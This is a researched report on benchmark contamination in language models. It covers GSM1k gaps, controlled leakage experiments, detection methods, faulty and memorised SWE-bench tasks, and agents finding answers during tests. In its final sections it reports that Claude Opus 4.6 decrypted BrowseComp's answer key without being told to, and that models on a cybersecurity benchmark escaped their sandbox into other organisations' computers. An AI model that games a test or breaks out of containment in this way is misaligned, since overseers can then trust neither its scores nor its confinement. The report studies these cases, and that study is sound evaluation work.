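| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −2.3 |

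Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on the new problems in GSM1k at almost every size. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern, less strongly, in the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps could solve many new problems. Phi-2 had a gap of 6.3 points but solved half of GSM1k, not far behind a Llama model with more than 25 times as many weights.

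With tests of this size, the standard error of a gap is about one point for a model that scores 90% and two points for one that scores 50%, so a single gap of two or three points means little. The pattern across a family of models is more informative.

The largest gap fell from 13.4 points in May to 8.0 in November. One likely cause is that the testing software's default limit of 256 tokens had been cutting off some models' answers before they finished reasoning. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and raised the limit to 1,000. Between the two versions, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct gained 1.3 points on GSM8K but 8.6 on GSM1k. The test also shrank from 1,250 problems to 1,205, but removing 45 problems would have added less than three points even if the model had failed all of them. It is less clear why the limit would have lowered scores more on the new problems than on the old ones, and the problem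 set may have changed in other ways.

Prompt wording also affected the gap. With solved examples from outside GSM8K and a different answer format, the gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 6.2 points to 2.3. For a DeepSeek mathematics model, the gap rose from −3.1 points to 6.4, as its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% with the standard prompt to 76.0% with the alternative. The standard prompt had evidently kept the model from showing most of its ability, which also concealed the gap.

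The scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer, which caused further errors. When people read the replies of 11 models, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 80.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K and from 82.5% to 95.2% on GSM1k, which removed its apparent advantage on the new problems. No model's gap between the two benchmarks changed by much more than three points, so the main finding holds, but the small negative gaps in the table probably come from scoring errors.

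### Leakage or a harder test

A gap can have several sources:

gap = recall of leaked items + other fitting to GSM8K + difference in difficulty + chance

A tester sees only the total score, so a difference in difficulty can look like leakage. Suppose that no model has seen either test, but GSM1k is slightly harder. A model that solves 95% of GSM8K might still solve 94% of GSM1k, because most of the problems are well within its ability. A model that finds more of the problems difficult might drop from 55% to 49%. The results would suggest leakage in the middling models and none in the best, which is roughly the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. They noted in the May version of their paper that every model scoring between 40% and 70% on GSM8K did worse on GSM1k.

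Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores helps separate difficulty from leakage, because a harder test should affect both models about equally. Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B scored 56.6% and 55.2% on GSM8K, but their gaps were 6.3 and 0.8 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.2% and 76.0%, with gaps of 6.2 and 0.9 points. In each pair, one model's gap is about five points larger, which a difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain. These pairs are hand-picked, and five points is only about twice the standard error, but together with the family patterns they make it likely that some models had fitted GSM8K too closely.

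A private twin cannot measure everything that inflates a score. Training a model on thousands of similar arithmetic problems may raise its scores on the public and private tests equally, leaving no gap.

### Do the models with large gaps remember the test?

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by measuring how probable each open model found the text of the GSM8K test set. For each problem, they calculated

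(1 / c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where c is the number of characters and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A higher value means that the model finds the text easier to predict. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The study calls this figure a correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another. If it is a correlation, as the accompanying Kendall's τ of 0.29 suggests, one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

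The measure is also imperfect, since a model that is good at predicting school mathematics will predict GSM8K well whether or not it was trained on it. The base version of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest value and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their gaps were nearly the same. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low value. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training (a model that grades steps of reasoning) passed on information about correct GSM8K solutions. Any model's developers may also have saved many versions during training and released the one with the best GSM8K score, which would fit the model to the test even if it was never trained on a test item.

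A small leak doesn't necessarily raise a score. Llemma's developers published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, but the models had almost no gap.

The strongest models may have had such small gaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models can solve the problems without remembering them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large had no gap although Mistral's other models did, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. The final figures weaken this argument a little, since one small Mistral model also had a gap of only 0.9 points. But ability must be part of the explanation, because if a model can solve 95% of the problems unaided, even a complete leak can add only five points. The small gaps therefore show that leakage raised these models' GSM8K scores very little,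 but not that the models had never seen the test. On a harder benchmark, the same amount of leakage could raise scores much more.

### Adding test answers in known doses

Researchers can avoid having to match two tests by deliberately training models on the answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight, so 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's.

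Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the problems solved almost none of them, like models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum, but the models had learned no mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and then changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, even for models trained on 316 copies.

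A more sensitive measure showed an effect from a single copy. Cross-entropy loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text, in this case the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss with

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computation used in training and R is the number of copies. C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls with more computation, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. They estimated E as 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. Nearly all the models trained on even one copy had a lower loss than the estimated limit for clean text. Taken literally, one copy of the test was worth more than unlimited computation without it. But the limit is an extrapolation from five small models, and the lower loss hardly changed how many problems they solved.

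The experiment does not establish 100 copies as a general danger level. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 100 copies of MATH would make up only 0.0014% of the text, which would tend to reduce the gain in scores. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The experiment covers too small a range of sizes to show which effect would be larger in a commercial model.

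*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models on questions whose answers are recorded only in a private list, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. Each question shows a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, a code identifying the question, and four options for the missing value.

Singh took two existing models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and trained two adapters (small sets of added weights) for each kind of task. Singh trained one adapter on the private records for half of the items and the other on the rest, repeating each record 32 times. Singh could then compare a version of the model trained on an item's answer with one that was not. This removes the difficulty problem that complicates GSM1k. The table shows accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

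| Model and task | Answer not leaked | Answer leaked | Gain | Gain on reworded item | Gain on restructured item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All of these gains are statistically significant but small compared with the 75 points that perfect recall would have added. Singh scaled the adapters to between 28% and 44% and sampled the answers with some randomness, which probably reduced the gains, so the figures don't show how much a typical leak adds. Singh also used only one dose, whereas the MATH experiment compared nine.

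Rewording eliminated the gains in the MATH experiment but not in Singh's, probably because the models had learned different things. In the MATH experiment, the small models had memorised long solutions as strings of text, and a reworded problem no longer triggered the right string. Singh's models had learned to connect a code with a value, and that connection remained useful when the surrounding text changed. A leaked answer of one word or one letter is closer to Singh's case.

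### What happens to a leak after further training

Further training on new text weakens the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text without adding more copies of the test. Models trained on few or no copies became better at predicting the MATH solutions, while those trained on many became worse because the copies now made up a smaller share of their training text. The turning point was 32 copies for models with 34 million weights and one copy for those with 93 million. An early leak may fade during a long training run, though this result concerns loss, not the number of problems solved.

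Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of those solutions, and worsened them for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models apparently learned some mathematics but forgot memorised solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test predictions. Giving every model equal practice before a test might therefore remove part of the advantage from a leak, but the evidence comes only from very small models.

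The score also depends on how the tester samples answers from the model. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of a clean model. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. For example, a model that reproduces each token correctly 99% of the time would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A leaked multiple-choice answer is much easier to recall because it needs just one correct token.

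Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the EleutherAI Harness, which they used for scoring, had marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. Before they helped to correct this fault in August 2025, a model that had memorised the whole test perfectly would have scored only about 70%.

### Detecting a leak from outside

Developers can search their training data for test items, but outsiders rarely have access to it. Even with access, a search for matching word sequences misses paraphrases. Singh cites earlier research in which paraphrased and translated test items got past such filters and still helped models overfit the benchmark.

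Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested how well translation hides a leak. They fine-tuned four open models on English MMLU training questions and added 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. The models' accuracy in English rose with each increase in the share of test questions added.

| Model | No leaked questions | All questions leaked in Arabic |
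|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Some of the gain may come from extra practice, because the models given larger doses of leaked answers also trained on more multiple-choice questions in total. Gemma initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have been learning the format. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, and Mistral's score fell sharply at the full dose.

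Two common detection methods mostly missed the Arabic questions. One shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model can give its original position. This method gave a clear signal for Llama at the two higher doses. At the 50% dose, Llama gave the correct position 64.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The method failed for Mistral and Qwen, even though Mistral had gained the most. The other method looks for text that is unusually predictable to the model. On MMLU, it separated leaked from unleaked questions no better than chance for any model.

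Abbas and colleagues then asked each question in English, Arabic and French. Independent guesses would agree across all three languages 6.25% of the time. For Qwen, agreement rose from 9.0% without a leak to 79.9% at the 50% dose. But Mistral's agreement rose only modestly, and a model that has learned the subject will also give the same answer in all three languages. Abbas and colleagues therefore don't treat agreement as proof of a leak.

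Many detection methods also need the probabilities a model gives each token, which companies often withhold. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's output. The tester gives the model the start of a document and asks for the next token, then repeats the request with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to help if the document is new to the model, but interfere if the model has memorised it. Only about 10% of positions in a text show any change, so the method concentrates on places where the document and the extracts share words. It tests 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes at most 3,200 requests.

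On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen seen dataset ranked above a randomly chosen unseen one about 95% of the time. The best earlier method that used only outputs reached 0.73. But the unseen texts were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in style or subject between old and new text may account for some of the success.

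The method worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as chat assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. MMLU, public since 2020, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues explain that a very capable model predicts much of a familiar text correctly with or without the extracts, which leaves few changes to count. Their method also requires writing the start of the model's reply, which some companies no longer allow. The researchers conclude that such tests alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

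An outside check that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Finding contamination also doesn't show that it raised scores, since the Llemma models were trained on some test items without any visible benefit.

### Published questions with hidden answers

Benchmarks such as ZeroSCROLLS hide only their answers, which keeps the answers out of training data if they appear nowhere else. Hiding the answers would have prevented the whole gain in Singh's experiment, because nobody could work them out from the questions.

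Ordinary benchmark questions are different because someone has to be able to answer them. People can solve published questions and post their solutions, and a developer can have a strong model answer the whole test and train a weaker one on the results. For example, a weak model that memorised Qwen3-8B's answers to the QuALITY questions could match Qwen3-8B's high score without being able to read a long story. The developer would not need the official answers, and the weak model would miss only the questions Qwen3-8B got wrong. Wang and Heckel raised scores without using a stronger model, by training each model on its own most common answers to the test questions.

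Hiding the reference protects a summarisation task better. ROUGE scores a summary by how closely its wording matches the reference, and another model's summary of the same document won't reproduce that wording. GovReport lacks this protection because its reference summaries are public.

Scale withheld GSM1k's questions as well as its answers, so that others couldn't solve them in advance. But to test commercial models, it had to send the questions to the companies that run them. Zhang and colleagues thought companies would not normally train on such requests, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. The questions and answers are now on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. A newer model could have trained on both tests, in which case a small gap between its scores would no longer be evidence that it hadn't memorised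 GSM8K.

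## Reference solutions in training data, and faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether language models can fix real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. The model receives a project's code from before a fix, along with the issue, the bug report or feature request that led to the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The gold reference is the human-written patch, called the gold patch, and the tests that came with it. The model's patch must pass the new tests, which fail on the old code, without breaking tests that the old code passed.

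Models don't have access to the gold patch or the new tests during evaluation. But both are on GitHub, where many model developers collect training data, so a model may already have been trained on the answer. The tests can also be a poor reference because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every patch that would solve the problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a screened version of SWE-bench. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 paid developers did the screening. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 without major problems. Companies soon reported SWE-bench Verified scores with most new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting these scores because models had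 memorised some of the answers and many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests.

### Recalling the gold patch

To look for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, issue, gold patch and tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details that it had not supplied. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply, or write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated the replies from no contamination to strong contamination, and another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published one example of strong contamination from each of the three models.

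| Model | What the prompt gave away | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and a hint that Django, a web framework, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" | The file, the method and the two lines of code that the gold patch added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and a short description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library | The file, the method, a comment in the code and the four lines of code below it |
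| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the issue and the exact lines changed in the gold patch, with line numbers |

These examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the fix. The fix deleted Claude's four lines from Astropy, so Claude could have learned them from any older copy of the library. Gemini's version of the issue already contained the corrected code, so Gemini could have known the code from the issue alone. GPT-5.2's patch also checked for a missing password, which the hint hadn't mentioned, but a careful programmer might have added that check without seeing the fix.

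OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but did not publish how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives figures for the whole benchmark. The models it tested began with only a task ID and a few fragments of the issue, without access to the code. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or its tests on more than 18% (at least 90 tasks). The 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it can sometimes guess from the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. The 18% figure is therefore better evidence of memorised solutions.

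Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that public answers make such a benchmark invalid. He points out that scores start near zero, so models don't simply memorise the answers. These low scores do suggest that being on GitHub isn't enough to make a task worthless, and they fit the finding that a few copies of the MATH test in the training data barely raised small models' scores. But low scores for early models are weak evidence about later ones, which may retain far more of what they were trained on.

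### Narrow and wide tests

For its other audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
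| Wide tests, which check for things the issue never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task with a narrow test asks for a change to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Users wanted it to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The gold patch did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that handles type hints correctly but uses a different function name therefore fails with an import error before any test can run.

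One task with a wide test concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p). This means finding each x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. For example, 289 is 17 × 17, so x = 0 solves x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17). The task describes only this fault, but the tests also cover two others that the programmers fixed in the same set of changes. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the others.

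The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that the 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is still enough to make the top of the leaderboard hard to interpret. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can pass a narrow test if it has memorized the gold patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, but the issue does not explicitly ask for that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django may have added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2". An equally good programmer who had never read about those versions would probably have failed. On such tasks, a higher score reflects memory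 more than programming ability.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all 500 tasks for tests that require more than the issue states. They gave two judge models each task's issue and tests, and flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct patch would fail the tests. Among tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. At least 90% of the top submissions had solved each of the sound tasks, so the method could wrongly flag a larger share of harder tasks.

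The judges flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark. One task is to stop Django from crashing when a user enters an enormous year, month or day, but its test accepts only the output "0-0-0". On average, the 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This gap alone doesn't show that the failed patches were correct, since the judges might have flagged harder tasks more often. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and rescored 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed.

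Some of those patches may have passed only because the new tests were too lenient. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The much higher rate on flagged tasks suggests that many correct patches had failed the original tests. Accepting all the patches that passed the looser tests would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, or up to 12 percentage points.

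Tests can also check too little. Aggarwal and Hu cite another study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank. Overly strict and overly weak tests push scores in opposite directions, so a total can look plausible while many individual results are wrong.

### Public and private splits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues had built it at Scale AI to address both problems (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They wrote a list of requirements for each task and named any functions the tests expected, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. They also divided the benchmark into three parts.

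| Split | Tasks | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private for future checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale publishes scores but not the tasks |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code, but a licence can't prevent it. The gold patches for the held-out tasks are also still in public projects, even though the tasks themselves are hidden, so only the commercial split has references that were never public.

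OpenAI's probing found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole gold patch. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic has since screened both benchmarks for problems that Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to have memorised, and left those problems out of its headline scores.

Models do worse on the commercial split than on the public one, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page. This is the expected result if memorised patches raise public scores.

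| Model | Public split | Commercial split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |

Scale takes this as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. The difference could also come from the code itself. Every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some public projects, while certain models solved more than half the tasks from other projects. A different selection of projects could therefore shift the average by several points without any memorisation. Scale wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K in difficulty and style, but took the commercial tasks from whatever the startups had built.

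The standard error of each difference is nearly three points, so the drop for Claude Opus 4.1 could also be due to chance, though the drop for GPT-5 probably isn't. The held-out split would allow a better comparison, because Scale designed it to resemble the public one. But its projects are also different, and Scale does not plan to put its results on the public leaderboards.

The drop looks much larger in later scores. Morph, a software vendor, lists GPT-5 at 14.9% on private code and 41.8% on the public split. But Scale had changed how it ran the public test, removing the cost limit for many models and allowing up to 250 turns instead of 50. GPT-5's public score rose by 18.7 points between its earlier and later listings, which accounts for most of the apparent 27-point gap.

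### The second audit and Scale's repairs

Scores on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that post to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did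 not flag, so any faults there would add to these totals.

The extra requirements Scale wrote sometimes conflicted with the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

A model can score 80.3% even if 34.1% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be passed. A model with that score passed about 587 tasks, while the engineers considered only 482 sound, so it must have passed at least 105 that they judged broken. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete patches pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 with other faults. It may have guessed what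 the tests required, remembered the gold patch or found it during the test. The engineers may also have been too strict about some tasks.

Scale published a revised public split in October 2026, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in the split. They first used AI agents to look for faults, partly by examining failed attempts. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which reported faults were real. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

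| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or its setup can decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of them had problems only with the grading software or its setup. The two rows in which the tests and instructions conflict cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the original set.

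Aggarwal and Hu had loosened the tests, but Dan and colleagues usually corrected the instructions instead. In one task, the instructions called for a folder's name, and models correctly reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", so the revised instructions require removing the ".app" ending. After each edit, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. Scale kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution shows that the new instructions can be enough for one competent person, though another might still read them differently.

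On the revised split, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%), so many of the failures on the original split may have been caused by faults in the benchmark. But Dan and colleagues had used failed attempts by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for faulty tasks, which may have slightly raised those two models' scores. The gold patches also remain public, so scores on the corrected tests can still reflect memory as well as skill.

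### Checking tests that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI, Scale and the Purdue University researchers Aggarwal and Hu could all examine the same public tasks, and so can their readers. This matters because OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better, so OpenAI may have had its own reasons for retiring one. But anyone can check OpenAI's claim about `get_annotation` by opening the task and seeing that the issue doesn't mention it.

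Outsiders can't do this for SWE-bench Pro's commercial split. Scale built it by the same process as the public split, and the published repairs cover only the public tasks. If 30% of the 276 commercial tasks were also broken, that would be about 83 tasks. A low score could then mean that private code is harder for models, that the models had no memorised patches to help them, or that correct patches failed the tests. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations because the tasks are kept secret to keep the answers out of training data.

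Organisers can check a hidden test themselves. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), an internal review by the research group Epoch AI found errors in part of its hidden FrontierMath benchmark. Reviewing tasks before release would be better, but the 93 developers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many faults. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, this happened because a test's quality depends on the patches it has to grade. A narrow test may wrongly fail an alternative solution that the reviewer didn't think of until a model wrote it.

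*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) addresses this by writing some of those patches in advance. Professional engineers created its 100 tasks, of which the organisers hold back 76, from unpublished code changes. Almost half the tasks come with control patches, including correct alternatives to the reference, which should pass, and lazy or deliberately deceptive patches, which should fail. A senior engineer also checks every task. Control patches can expose both narrow and weak tests without showing the tasks to outsiders, but they cover only the solutions the engineers thought of.

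An organiser could also let independent reviewers inspect a hidden test under a confidentiality agreement. If they examined 60 randomly chosen commercial tasks and found 18 broken, they could report that an estimated 30% of the commercial tasks were broken, with a margin of error of about 10 points, without revealing any of the tasks. The public would have to trust the reviewers' judgement, but would no longer depend entirely on the company that built the test.

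In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain and what the organisers did to limit leakage. It would also include a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so others could not exclude the tasks it considered broken and recalculate the scores.

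A private benchmark's developers can't publish all of this, because a list of unstated requirements would give away parts of the test. They could still publish the number of tasks with each fault and the scores before and after removing those tasks. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which is more important now that OpenAI has called for more privately written tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", but disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.

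## Answers found on the web during the test

A model that can search the web may find an answer during the test even if it never trained on it. This kind of leakage has become more important as developers test models as agents, which work in steps, such as running a search, reading a page and deciding what to do next. An agent that searches for a phrase from a test question may find a page where somebody has posted the question with its answer.

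In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort leaks by the countermeasure each one defeats, and argue that keeping a test set private stops only the leak of test items into training data. Whether a model picks up answers during a test depends on the run, the model and its tools, so a benchmark's creators can't rule it out in advance. The answer may be on the web, or already in the test environment, as when a coding task comes with a later version of the project that contains the fix. An agent may also break out of its environment. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sealed system and got into other organisations' computers, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

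### BrowseComp and its encrypted answers

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test how well agents find obscure facts on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. People wrote hard questions with short answers that are easy to check, and confirmed that the models of the time couldn't solve them. For example, a question of this kind might ask for a novel from the 1990s whose author trained as a vet and whose cover shows a lighthouse in Wales. Someone could spend hours finding the book but only minutes checking a suggested title.

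OpenAI encrypted the published answers so that anyone could score an agent without the answers appearing on the web as readable text. It also included a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find benchmark files and filter them out of their training data. Both measures are mainly meant to prevent leaks through training.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had got round the encryption. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model, without being told to, worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

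Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the effect on the model's scores. In one set-up, a coordinating copy of the model gave research tasks to other copies. Improved checks flagged 11 of this set-up's 1,266 answers as "unintended solutions", a label that does not distinguish answers found on leaked pages from those taken from the decrypted key. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent set-up, the checks found three answers that earlier checks had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

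Each correction changes the score by three questions, or about a quarter of a point, while the standard error of either score is about one point. The rule for handling flagged answers made more difference than the leaks did. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the first score would have been 85.9%. Rerunning the questions gives a better estimate of the model's ability than marking them wrong, because an agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway.

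These figures include only cases that Anthropic detected. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic blocked a list of websites and had another Claude model read every transcript for signs of a leak. Staff then reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. An improved version of the checks later found three more cases. This method also depends on accurate transcripts, and Angulo and colleagues note that investigators of the July 2026 breakout found altered ones.

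### GAIA and its withheld answers

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general AI assistants on 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people. The answers to 300 of them are private. Assistants answer zero-shot in a prescribed format, and a program checks for a near-exact match. In 2023, people averaged 92%, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins.

A published example question from GAIA is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. An agent is supposed to search the web for the answer, which is 90. But it could also find the answer in a copy of GAIA's validation answers and get the same score. For the 300 test questions, an agent can't find an official answer file, only solutions that other people may have posted.

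GAIA's organisers now accept submissions only for the test set. They closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative", but did not say whether leaks were the reason. A test-set entry from June 2026 scored 93.4%, slightly above the human average from 2023. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard still scores agents on 165 validation questions, whose answers are public.

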